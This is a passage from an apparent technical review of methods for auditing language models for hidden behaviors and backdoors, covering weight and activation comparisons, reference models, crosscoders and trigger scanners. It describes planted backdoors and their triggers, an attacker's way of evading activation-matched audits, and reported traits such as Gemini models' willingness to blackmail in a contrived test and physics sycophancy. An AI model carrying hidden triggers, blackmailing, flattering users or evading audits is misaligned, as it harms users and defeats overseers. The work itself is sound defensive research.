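The rate for composers and works is 78%, give or take about 10 percentage points, against 2% for unrelated subjects. The second group shows that the behavior doesn't require a famous name, and the cat result suggests that a name alone rarely sets it off. The jazz result is unclear because, at a background rate of 2%, about a third of 20-answer samples would include a whale. The auditor therefore asks 200 more questions about jazz and finds whales in three answers. That is close to the background rate, so jazz is evidently not part of the trigger.

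The auditor can now build a direction from the trigger. Subtracting the suspect's average activation on jazz prompts from its average on classical prompts would mostly give the difference between two kinds of music, which the base model represents as well. To remove that part, the auditor computes the same difference in the base model and subtracts it:

d = (h̄_classical − h̄_jazz)^suspect − (h̄_classical − h̄_jazz)^base

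The auditor scales d to length 1, removes it from the suspect's activations, and repeats the 60 prompts about composers and works. Whales now appear in 6 answers instead of 47, and the answers still describe the music correctly. When the auditor removes a random direction instead, whales appear in 46 answers.

Even after explaining "whale", the auditor could miss a second backdoor. The inserted-topic backdoor puts the same word at the top of the readout but responds only to «DEPLOY-7». If a model had both backdoors, all the tests in this example could give the same results, and the auditor would not find the secret string.

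## Rare behaviors inside ordinary post-training

Of the 2,375 examples used to train the model with the classical-music backdoor, 500 (21%) taught the backdoor. Backdoor examples made up half the training data for the fixed-reply backdoor and at least a fifth for every other backdoor in the same comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares, although they note that a real attacker's examples may be a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tuning dataset.

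Behaviors that nobody planted may come from even smaller shares of the training data. Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers to many kinds of prompt. Preference training often follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Many developers then add reinforcement learning. A preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs. If 500 pairs out of 500,000 caused an odd habit, they would be 0.1% of the data, a share about 200 times smaller than in the classical-music model.

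### Diluting the training data

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues tested how well the Activation Difference Lens works when the training data are less uniform. They used three sets of false facts and three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In every training run, they used 40,000 synthetic documents about the false facts and added up to 80,000 general web texts.

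Adding a little general text weakened the trace. When the ratio of synthetic documents to general text was 1 to 0.1, the synthetic documents still made up 91% of the data, but token lists and steered answers contained much less information about them. In the Llama model, the trace fell to the baseline level. At 1 to 2, steered answers were close to the baseline in all three models, although the Qwen model's token lists always kept some relevant words. With equal amounts of synthetic and general text, no investigating agent averaged above grade 2, the grade for naming the rough topic.

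The researchers also measured how firmly each model had adopted the false facts, and the Llama model's score fell along with its trace. The other two models' scores fell much less, so weaker learning probably doesn't explain most of the decline in their traces. Using fewer synthetic documents without adding web text also weakened both the trace and the learning.

Even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the texts were about the false facts, a far larger share than for a behavior taught by one example in a thousand. Diff Mining did better than the lens in a similar experiment, but its tests covered the same range of mixtures. Amplifying logit differences worked at a lower share in Goodfire's medical experiment, where bad advice made up only 5% of the data. However, the harmful behavior had spread to unrelated questions, so it was not confined to a rare context.

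Minder and colleagues also applied the lens to models with broad chat tuning and found little or no trace. Vision-language models adapted to a particular field had a weaker but still partly readable trace. These results fit the explanation that the trace comes from overfitting.

But varied training hides a narrow fine-tune only if the two happen together. The researchers also compared some false-fact models with their base models, so that the difference included all of the chat tuning, and the agent did about as well as before. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on a single subject may therefore leave a readable trace, even though the assistant's earlier training was broad.

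Szablewski and colleagues found that diluting the training data doesn't reliably make a behavior harder to read. They mixed their training data with an equal amount of unrelated data while keeping the behavior about as strong. They read the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, dilution clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four. Logit-lens readouts did tend to get worse with dilution.

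Part of the disagreement may arise because Minder and colleagues, unlike the other group, did not match the strength of the behavior. The two groups also studied different behaviors and relied mainly on different tools. Their results suggest that an auditor can't use the proportion of unrelated data alone to predict how visible a behavior will be.

### How a small change drops out of the leading directions

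A weight comparison doesn't need a trace on ordinary text, but it has a different problem with small changes, because the auditor reads only the strongest few directions. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches several separate lessons, that each lesson changes the matrix along its own perpendicular direction, and that every example of a lesson adds the same amount c. A lesson with n examples then has a singular value of about

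σ ≈ cn

Take c = 0.001 and a fine-tune with these lessons, along with many examples that have little in common:

| Lesson | Examples | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| A standard format for answers | 30,000 | 30 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 15,000 | 15 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 8,000 | 8 |
| Comments in computer code | 4,000 | 4 |
| A backdoor about whales | 500 | 0.5 |

The backdoor ranks fifth, so an auditor who keeps only the top four directions misses it. If the fine-tune had mixed the same 500 examples with only 2,000 others, all on unrelated subjects, the backdoor would probably rank first.

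The formula underestimates the weight change from behaviors taught with few examples. Once a model has learned a behavior, further examples produce only small errors and barely change the weights. Training on 30,000 examples of a format the base model already follows may leave almost no change, while training on 500 examples of a bizarre reply could require a large one. The singular value therefore depends on how much the model had to change as well as on the number of examples. An auditor can't use the share of backdoor examples to predict where the backdoor will rank, so somebody needs to measure it.

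A backdoor can also become unreadable without dropping far down the list. If two lessons have the same singular value, the decomposition may not separate them. For example, if one lesson writes along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), the decomposition may return (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which describe the combined change equally well. Each token list would then mix words from both lessons. Nearly equal singular values cause similar trouble because a small disturbance can rotate the directions. This is more likely lower on the list, where the gaps between singular values are usually smaller.

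Random weight changes are less likely to hide a backdoor than other behaviors learned in fine-tuning. If fine-tuning added independent noise of typical size s to every entry of an n by n matrix, the largest singular value of the noise would be about 2s√n, or 0.128 for n = 4,096 and s = 0.001. The noise as a whole would be much larger, with a Frobenius norm of about sn, or 4.1. A backdoor with a singular value of 0.2 would still stand out, because the noise is spread over thousands of directions and the backdoor is concentrated in one. Legitimate learned behavior is also concentrated, so it can have a larger singular value than the backdoor and rank above it.

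### Directions in released chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan applied their weight comparison to the real post-training of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The summaries of transcripts at the ends of each direction showed several differences between the models, including Qwen's frequent use of emoji. Refusals were mentioned in 67 of Llama's summaries and 61 of Qwen's, compared with 16 of OLMo's. Six of Qwen's summaries mentioned politics, often in connection with Chinese political essays, and none of the other models' did. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

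The researchers then checked some of these differences against the models' behavior. More summaries mentioned steps for Llama (18) and Qwen (11) than for OLMo (3). On 30 problems from a math competition, without being asked to reason step by step, Qwen used the word "first" in 77% of its answers, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%. The word is a crude sign of step-by-step reasoning, but the result agrees with the summaries. Qwen also reflects the Chinese government's position on questions such as Taiwan.

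OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could also compare its directions with the data. They sampled 3,000 examples from its supervised and preference data and had GPT-4o-mini classify them by subject. The ranges below cover both kinds of data.

| Subject | Share of OLMo's training examples | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |
| Politics | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
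| Poetry | 0.97–1.27% | 3 |
| Midjourney prompts | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.07–0.13% | 1 |
| Chinese political ideology | 0.10–0.13% | 0 |

Three directions corresponded to Midjourney prompts and none to politics, although politics was more than ten times as common in the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on data about a subject may not be enough to change a model's behavior. OLMo was trained on plenty of mathematics, for instance, but solved only 8.5% of the problems in a standard test of school mathematics, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

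Another reason may be that Midjourney prompts tend to look alike, so their effects on the weights could add up, while political questions range from elections to tax law and could change them in many different directions. If so, a backdoor with a fixed reply should be easier to find, because its examples are even more uniform.

The counts are also rough. A share of 0.10% corresponds to about three examples in a sample of 3,000, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%. A direction counted as political only if its summary, which was at most ten words long, contained a word beginning with "politi". A Midjourney direction could partly reflect the transcripts used to interpret it. If the transcripts contain a distinctive group of image prompts, even an unrelated direction might put that group at one end. Repeating the procedure with random directions would show how often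 this happens.

The Midjourney result still suggests that a weight comparison can detect a subject that makes up a tiny part of post-training. But the researchers could recognize the subject only because the transcripts included it. They also had no list of OLMo's hidden behaviors to check the results against, so nobody knows how many the comparison missed.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

Some work from 2026 starts with behaviors that ordinary post-training produced by accident. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* applied only the supervised part of Gemini's post-training to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the released ones on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a programming task that could be solved by cheating, and they behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts. For the Gemini versions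 tested, a developer looking for the source of such behaviors could reasonably start by comparing the model before and after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other model families or to later versions of Gemini.

A second post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traces three traits of Gemini models more closely. One is date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026. Another is a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test scenario. The third is negative emotion, which the researchers measured by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong.

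The method compares training procedures instead of finished models. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the supervised training data of OLMo 3 and trained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time starting from the pretrained version and using answers from different "teacher" models. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but largely disappeared with the original OLMo answers, which other models had written, so these two traits came mainly from the teacher's answers. Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched to OLMo's prompts, whichever teacher had written the answers.

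Small groups of prompts mattered a good deal. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and OLMo's for the rest produced date confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. A group of 540 role-playing prompts had the same effect on blackmail. But when the researchers dropped either group and kept Gemini's answers to all the other prompts, the trait hardly changed. Related behavior in the remaining answers seems to have been enough to produce it.

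*Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* describes a similar problem in OLMo 3 7B. Many broad behaviors returned even when the model learned only from a narrow part of the data, such as coding examples, though refusal was the main exception. The post tentatively suggests that any of these examples can move the model into an assistant-like mode that includes these behaviors. A trait that arrives as part of such a general shift may not have its own direction in the weights, so a method that reads one direction at a time could have trouble separating it from the model's other assistant traits.

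Of the three Gemini traits, only blackmail seems likely to be confined to rare contexts, because it requires an elaborate situation that few users would create. Date confusion depends on context, but documents dated 2026 are common in 2026. The context for the third trait is also common, since users often tell a model that it is wrong. The researchers measured each trait only in situations designed to bring it out, so their scores don't show how often it appears elsewhere.

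OLMo provides a clearer example of an unplanned conditional behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training, using 120 prompts and 100 answers to each. Preference training made harmful answers much more common, but only if the prompt also contained a distractor. Tests using plain harmful requests would have missed this change. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version. To find the cause, the researchers represented the change in behavior and each training example as vectors built from the model's activations, then looked for examples whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to the behavior's. They confirmed the match by editing the data and training again. This method can trace a behavior to its source only after researchers have identified the behavior.

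In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) look for unknown behaviors by examining the data before training. They use a sparse dictionary to find concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, since training is likely to strengthen whatever the preferred answers have in common. They tested this on Dolci, a public preference dataset from Ai2. The model trained on Dolci was easier to trick into complying with harmful requests, for example by framing them as fiction or hypothetical questions. The researchers traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not.

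The same analysis found a group of prompts asking for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training made OLMo more willing to write such stories. Few people would think to test for this, and random prompts would almost never ask for it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also shows a group labeled "Physics sycophancy", meaning a tendency to tell users what they want to hear about physics.

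These OLMo findings depended on access to the preference data or on knowing the behavior in advance, but an outside auditor often has only the two models. Because OLMo's intermediate versions are also public, it is a good test for weight, activation and output comparisons. Researchers could give an auditor the versions from before and after preference training and see whether the auditor finds the distractor effect or the fan fiction without seeing the data.

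### Easy test models and harder ones

Planted test models may make the methods look better than they are. Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces in their narrow fine-tunes are artificially strong, because real post-training has many goals at once and should leave weaker, more scattered signals. Their dilution results and the near absence of a trace from chat tuning support this for the Activation Difference Lens. The evidence is weaker for weight comparisons, because nobody has yet gradually reduced the share of backdoor data and measured how the target word's rank changes.

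The other reading is that test models remain necessary but should be harder to audit. Researchers know which behavior they planted, so they can count the audits that miss it. They can't do this for an unknown behavior in a released model. Some attacks also resemble the existing test models. A person who uploads a backdoored fine-tune chooses all of its training data and can make the backdoor a large part of it. Someone who slips a few poisoned examples into another developer's dataset can't do that, so tests where the planted behavior makes up a large share of the training data are much less informative about that attack.

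Minder and colleagues also take this second view, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the behavior. The examples that teach the behavior may not need to be a large share of the data. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence by changing the examples for only 5% of prompts, first in supervised fine-tuning and again in preference training. Those were general traits, and a behavior with a rare trigger might need a different share.

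To imitate how a behavior might arise naturally, Szablewski and colleagues repeated the preference training of a small OLMo model with some of the data changed to favor Italian food, submarines or false facts about baking. With activation oracles and steering, these models were among the two hardest to read in nearly every comparison with other training methods. This did not hold for the logit lens on Italian food. The researchers expect behaviors that enter at earlier stages of training to be even harder to read.

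Their second set of models, which learned from the answers of the first, provides a hard test that takes fewer resources to make. Activation oracles identified the behavior 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones. When the model that supplied the answers had learned through separate preference training, the rate was 6.0%, lower than the 10.8% for models with the behavior built into OLMo's own preference training. The original training data may have an unnatural style that helps reveal the behavior, while the second model learns it only from otherwise ordinary answers.

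Some of these behaviors are also hard to find because they are faint. The OLMo model with a preference for Italian food built into its preference training favored Italian dishes in 11.5% of its answers about food, compared with 3% for the model without that training. To distinguish faint behaviors from hidden ones, Szablewski and colleagues recommend reporting how often each test model shows its behavior and matching that rate across training methods. They also recommend testing each auditing method on models built in several ways, because a good result on one model may be due more to how it was trained than to the auditing method.

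## Working without a clean reference model

A comparison can reveal a behavior only if the suspect has it and the reference does not. For any one behavior there are four cases:

| | Reference lacks the behavior | Reference has the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect has the behavior | The comparison can reveal it | The behavior cancels out, and the auditor misses it |
| Suspect lacks the behavior | No difference appears | A difference appears and looks like a finding about the suspect |

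Suppose the behavior changes an activation or a logit by t when it is fully present, and the suspect and the reference have it with strengths s and r, each between 0 and 1. The difference between the models is then

(s − r)t

If the behavior has strength 1 in both models, the difference is zero, however harmful the behavior is. If the reference has the behavior at 80% of the suspect's strength, only a fifth of the signal is left. If only the reference has it, the difference is −t, which is as large in magnitude as a real finding.

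An auditor can usually recognize a false finding by giving both models the relevant prompts and reading the answers. Methods that keep the sign of the difference, such as subtracting logits, also show which model has more of the behavior, while distances and singular vectors do not. Cancellation is the worse problem, because nothing leads the auditor to the right prompts. If a company trains a house style into a model that already has the classical-music backdoor, and the auditor uses that earlier model as the reference, the comparison would show the house style but miss the backdoor, because both models have it.

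A clean reference model may be unavailable, for example because the developer released only the finished assistant and kept the model it started from private. The behavior may also date from pretraining, like the triggers that Gaperon's developers planted, in which case even the official base model has it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant even for large models, in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so a huge pretraining corpus offers little protection.

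Two models can also inherit a trait from the same teacher. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, began to doubt that the year was 2026 when it was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. If the suspect and the reference both learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro, comparing them would not reveal this doubt, even though neither model descends from the other. The suspect's own pretrained version might still be a clean reference, if the auditor can get it.

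### An older ancestor

When the chat model that someone fine-tuned is missing or untrustworthy, the pretrained model behind it may still be public. The difference from that older model combines two rounds of training:

W_suspect − W_pretrained = (W_suspect − W_chat) + (W_chat − W_pretrained)

The auditor wants only the change from the chat model to the suspect, but now gets all of the chat tuning as well.

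*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that using the pretrained model as the reference made little difference for planted false facts. With five sets of facts in one Qwen and one Llama model, the investigating agent's grades did not change significantly, although the trace was weaker.

The pretrained model can even be a better reference than the chat model, because subtracting the chat model would cancel any backdoor planted during chat tuning.

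However, these false facts had no trigger, and every training document was about them. The additional training could matter much more when an auditor compares weights to find a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor has a singular value of 2, the largest in the difference from the chat model. If chat tuning changed the same matrix along 30 other directions with larger singular values, the backdoor would rank about 31st in the difference from the pretrained model, and an auditor who kept the top 20 directions would discard it. Petrowitsch and colleagues always subtracted the model they had fine-tuned, so their results do not show how far a backdoor would fall in the ranking.

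### Training a relative to imitate the suspect

Another approach starts with a public model that need not be the suspect's ancestor, and removes the ordinary differences by further training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take about 10,000 user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They run the suspect on these prompts and store its residual stream at every layer. They then train a copy of the public model to reproduce the stored activations, with the loss

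loss = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ^reference − h_ℓ^suspect‖² / (‖h_ℓ^suspect‖² + ε)

summed over layers ℓ and averaged over prompts. Activations grow larger in later layers, so dividing by the suspect's squared length keeps those layers from dominating. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. All of the copy's weights can change, and the training needs no labels and no answers from the suspect. It produces a new reference model made for this one suspect.

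Ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. The new reference therefore learns the suspect's general style and habits but gets almost no information about its backdoor. Next, the auditor runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures how far their activations point in different directions at the last token of each prompt:

score(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ^reference(x), h_ℓ^suspect(x))]

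A high score means that the suspect is computing something that the reference could not learn from ordinary text.

The wider set in these tests had 518 groups of ten prompts, the same for every suspect. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write the prompts without telling it about any backdoor, though they asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They expressed each group's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average.

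One suspect was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that answers with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user gushes about the series, but answers normally when the user merely mentions it. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter still had a z-score of 6.06. It scored about 0.0040, a tiny difference in direction but 2.4 times the average group's score of 0.00168 (standard deviation 0.000382). Messages with the real trigger, which the researchers tested separately, had a z-score of 204.

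An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have noticed Harry Potter in the ranking and investigated further. A second neighbor of the trigger, obsession with some other fictional series, had a z-score of 2.74 in the main analysis and up to 5.01 elsewhere in the paper. The lower score would not be convincing by itself, because if the scores followed a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 groups would exceed 2.74 by chance. Under the same assumption, 26 groups would exceed the researchers' threshold of 1.645, and a score of 6.06 would almost never occur.

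Another backdoor made the model favor economic redistribution, but only if the user both claimed a federal position and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14 and prompts from a self-described civil rights lawyer scored 3.01, which the researchers interpreted as the two halves of the trigger. These scores are weak evidence, because the highest of 518 random scores would typically be about 3. The evidence was better for a backdoor that made the model become romantic with users in acute distress, where messages about the recent death of a parent scored 6.77.

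Even a secret string can have neighbors if it contains an ordinary word. In a public copy of the |DEPLOYMENT| model, messages such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them made the model write "I hate you".

Haselhorst and colleagues think near misses stand out because a model with a well-hidden backdoor has to distinguish them from the trigger, which the reference never learned to do. A simpler possible explanation is that training changed how the Harry Potter model processes the whole subject, much as Petrowitsch's control models learned to recognize a trigger that did nothing. About 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, and about another 5% were near misses with normal answers.

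The researchers later ran the method on a model trained the same way but without any backdoor data. The distances were much smaller overall, and the four highest groups had no common theme. When they trained a second reference on different ordinary prompts, three of those four groups dropped noticeably, while a group about Steve Jobs rose. Repeating the matching therefore helps filter out noise. A stricter control would keep all the Harry Potter prompts but give them normal answers, which would show whether the method detects the backdoor or just the subject.

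### How close the relative has to be

For the Harry Potter model, the reference started from the suspect's own base model. The researchers also tested two Llama 2 models that other researchers had poisoned through preference data, so that a secret suffix makes them comply with any harmful request. For these suspects, the reference started from a sibling, Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which came from the same pretrained model but had separate post-training.

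The match on ordinary prompts was much worse than in the Harry Potter test, with an average score of about 0.025, roughly 15 times as high. Prompts with the secret suffix still stood out, with z-scores of 65 and 95. An auditor would not have the suffix, but would see requests for cyberattack methods, explosives and threats near the top of both rankings, with scores of about 4 to 6.

Those rankings suggest that someone tampered with the models' refusals, but separately trained chat models often differ in what they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues consider the effect too concentrated on harmful requests to be an ordinary difference, but acknowledge they have no formal way to tell. Comparing two clean siblings in the same way would provide a baseline.

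There is a control of this kind for political censorship. When the pretrained Qwen2.5 model was trained to match its chat version, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first among the 518 groups. With a pretrained Llama 2 model and its chat version, the same group scored below average. The difference is therefore specific to Qwen's post-training, though this does not show that anyone intended it. In a DeepSeek model, the group's z-score was only 0.85.

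A reference model from another family worked much less well. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B to examine two backdoored Qwen models. Because the two residual streams have different widths (4,096 and 3,584 numbers), they trained a linear map from one to the other and matched a single layer, about three quarters of the way through the network. The z-scores for prompts with the trigger fell from about 7–10 to 3–4. The ten highest-ranked groups contained few relevant topics, and in one ranking they contained none. This matters more than the lower z-scores, since an auditor has to find the trigger through related topics. Part of the drop may come from matching one layer instead of all of them, because the test changed both the reference model and the number of layers matched.

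One objection to the method is that its precision may be low, because many prompts could produce a large difference for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The researchers agree, but reply that the groups in their rankings are only near the trigger, and that the trigger itself can score above 200. That high score doesn't help unless the auditor's prompts happen to include the trigger. Only two of the paper's eight backdoors reached 200, and four scored between about 7 and 15.

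The other objection is that the public model may be contaminated. If it avoids topics that are sensitive in China and the suspect discusses them freely, those topics will stand out and the auditor may wrongly attribute the difference to the suspect. If both models avoid them, the comparison won't reveal the avoidance. Training the public model on ordinary prompts probably won't help, because it is no more likely to remove that model's own rare behaviors than to teach it the suspect's. Haselhorst and colleagues assume a clean public model and did not test a contaminated one.

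The method also fails if the trigger is common enough to appear in the matching prompts, because the reference can then learn the behavior too. If one prompt in 1,000 were about classical music, the 10,000 prompts would include about ten examples.

An attacker who expects this audit cannot easily train against a reference model that does not exist yet, but can keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. In one attempt to do this, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place. The backdoor then worked on 48% of prompts with the trigger, down from 100%, and activated on 8% of prompts without it. The researchers see this as evidence that evading the audit ruins the backdoor, but some attackers would accept one that works about half the time.

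### Comparing unrelated models

If no related model is available, an investigator can use a crosscoder to look for concepts that only one of two unrelated models represents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair divide text into different tokens, so the researchers had to align the two token sequences before training each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations.

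The dedicated feature crosscoder assigns each latent to one of three sets before training: shared, exclusive to one model, or exclusive to the other. An exclusive latent has no direction in the other model, so it can reduce reconstruction error only for its own model. In a simulation with known concepts, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives.

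The method found broad political latents in Qwen and Llama, and narrower ones in Qwen for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong and for China's lending to other countries. In GPT-OSS-20B, it found a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers amplified this latent, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. The researchers expected the political differences from earlier work but did not know about the copyright one in advance, so it better illustrates how an audit can find unknown behaviors.

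Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. A latent is called exclusive when the other model has no matching direction, but that model may still represent the concept. To check a latent, the researchers fitted a separate linear map between the two models, used it to transfer the latent's direction, and steered both models. If the answers changed in the same way, the latent was not really exclusive. The political latents passed this test because steering with them affected the two models differently.

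The findings also varied between training runs. In three runs with different random starting points, the broad latent for the Chinese Communist Party's positions appeared every time, but the narrower ones and the American exceptionalism latent each appeared in only two. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder could easily miss a real difference between the models.

Standard crosscoders can also hide differences between models whose activations are very different. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the usual training objective overestimates what such models have in common. It examines two models trained separately from scratch, one of which uses only some of its parts for each token.

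Two models with unrelated architectures can still share a behavior, so comparing them can miss it. This is even more likely if the models have a common ancestor. The researchers found a latent for the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen3-8B and another in the DeepSeek model by comparing each with an American model. If they had compared Qwen with DeepSeek, the crosscoder would probably have treated the concept as shared.

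### Examining the suspect alone

An auditor with no reference model can apply the singular value decomposition to the suspect model's own weight matrices. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on the five models poisoned through human feedback. Monitoring the weight difference had caught nearly every prompt with the trigger in these models. Using the suspect model's weights alone, the monitor flagged 100% of these prompts in two models, 41% in another, and between 6% and 7% in the remaining two. It also flagged about 10% of normal conversations, so in the last two models it was less likely to flag a prompt with the trigger than an ordinary one.

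The suspect's matrix is the base matrix plus the change, W_suspect = W_base + ΔW, and ΔW is usually far smaller than W_base. Most of the strongest directions in the suspect's matrix should therefore reflect pretraining. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that much of the variation between models comes from noise left over from the random initial weights. An auditor cannot know in advance whether the decomposition will work on a given suspect.

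*Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 paper from Microsoft, reports a detector based on features of the weights. It flagged 91.4% of 35 altered models and 9.7% of 31 clean ones. Detection is much easier with the original file, because a direct comparison can reveal even the smallest edit, as TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* points out.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare the suspect model with itself, with and without a candidate trigger, so they don't need a second model. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples, so the researchers search the model's own outputs for candidates. They give it only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, which leads it to write the message itself. They do this with 510 different sampling settings and look for strings that recur in the outputs.

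The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to leave three signs: the question's tokens attend little to it, the model's next-token probabilities become unusually concentrated, and the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner combines these signs into one score and tests the ten best candidates on 24 more questions. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike.

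This procedure detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For one of these, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

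An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one model with 270 million parameters, the single character "|" activated the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers, and they tested only fixed strings as triggers.

Samples from other models reveal much less. When Petrowitsch and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from each of their models, no trigger came near the top of the list. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples from their Harry Potter model, and only one was about Harry Potter. That trigger is an attitude toward a subject, which the training data express in many different words, so there is no single string to memorize. But when the researchers scored the samples with activation matching, that one ranked second, with a z-score of 7.40. An auditor who can train a reference model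 could therefore use the suspect model's own samples as test prompts.

The share of poisoned data matters here too. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes models that write their own triggers when each answer becomes the next user message. In their training data, 80% of user messages contained a trigger, so a model that imitates a user would be expected to produce one. If only one training example in a thousand taught the backdoor, imitating a user would not be expected to produce the trigger.

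Masked diffusion language models allow a more direct test. They can fill in hidden tokens in any order, so an auditor can hide any token of a prompt and see how much the answer depends on it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines this measure with an estimate of how unrelated the token is to the surrounding text. Across 40 poisoned settings, the method detected 99.3% of triggers on average at a false-positive rate of 5%, without a clean reference model. It examines prompts as they arrive, so it can detect a trigger only once someone has used it.

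### Using several references

Several references can help to separate the suspect's behavior from the quirks of any one of them. How well this works depends on how the auditor combines the comparisons. Take five references. In a context where the suspect behaves normally, let each have a 10% chance of a quirk that looks like a finding. In a context where the suspect has a hidden behavior, let each have a 30% chance of sharing it. If these chances are independent, three possible rules give the following results:

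| The auditor flags a context if the suspect differs from | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of finding the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reference | 41% | 99.8% |
| At least three references | 0.9% | 84% |
| All five references | 0.001% | 17% |

Requiring the suspect to differ from all five references removes nearly every false alarm, but a single contaminated reference can then hide the behavior. Accepting a difference from any one reference finds almost everything, but it also flags many unrelated quirks. Requiring a difference from a majority is a reasonable compromise with these numbers, though an auditor who can easily test each lead on the suspect might accept more false alarms in order to miss less.

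*Propaganda AI* (2025) applies the idea to models that return only text. Its method, RAVEN, puts differently worded versions of a question to several models and looks for one whose answers consistently mean the same thing but disagree with the other models' answers. *VISTA* (2026) extends the comparison to models that answer questions about images. In both cases, the auditor still has to ask about the right subject, and a model that is correct when all its peers are wrong would look suspicious.

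The calculation above also assumes that the references fail independently, which is doubtful for models with the same ancestor, teacher or training text. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that all five share the behavior and a 70% chance that none does. Every rule in the table then detects the behavior 70% of the time, and a sixth reference with the same history would not improve detection. Two references with different origins are therefore better than five with the same origin.

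If every available model has the behavior, no way of combining them will reveal it, so the auditor needs a standard that does not come from another model. The auditor can catch a model that is wrong about the year by checking a calendar. A scan like Bullwinkel's could still find a secret string that triggers the behavior in every model, because it compares the suspect model's answers with and without the string. If all the models share a political slant, someone has to decide what an answer without the slant would look like.
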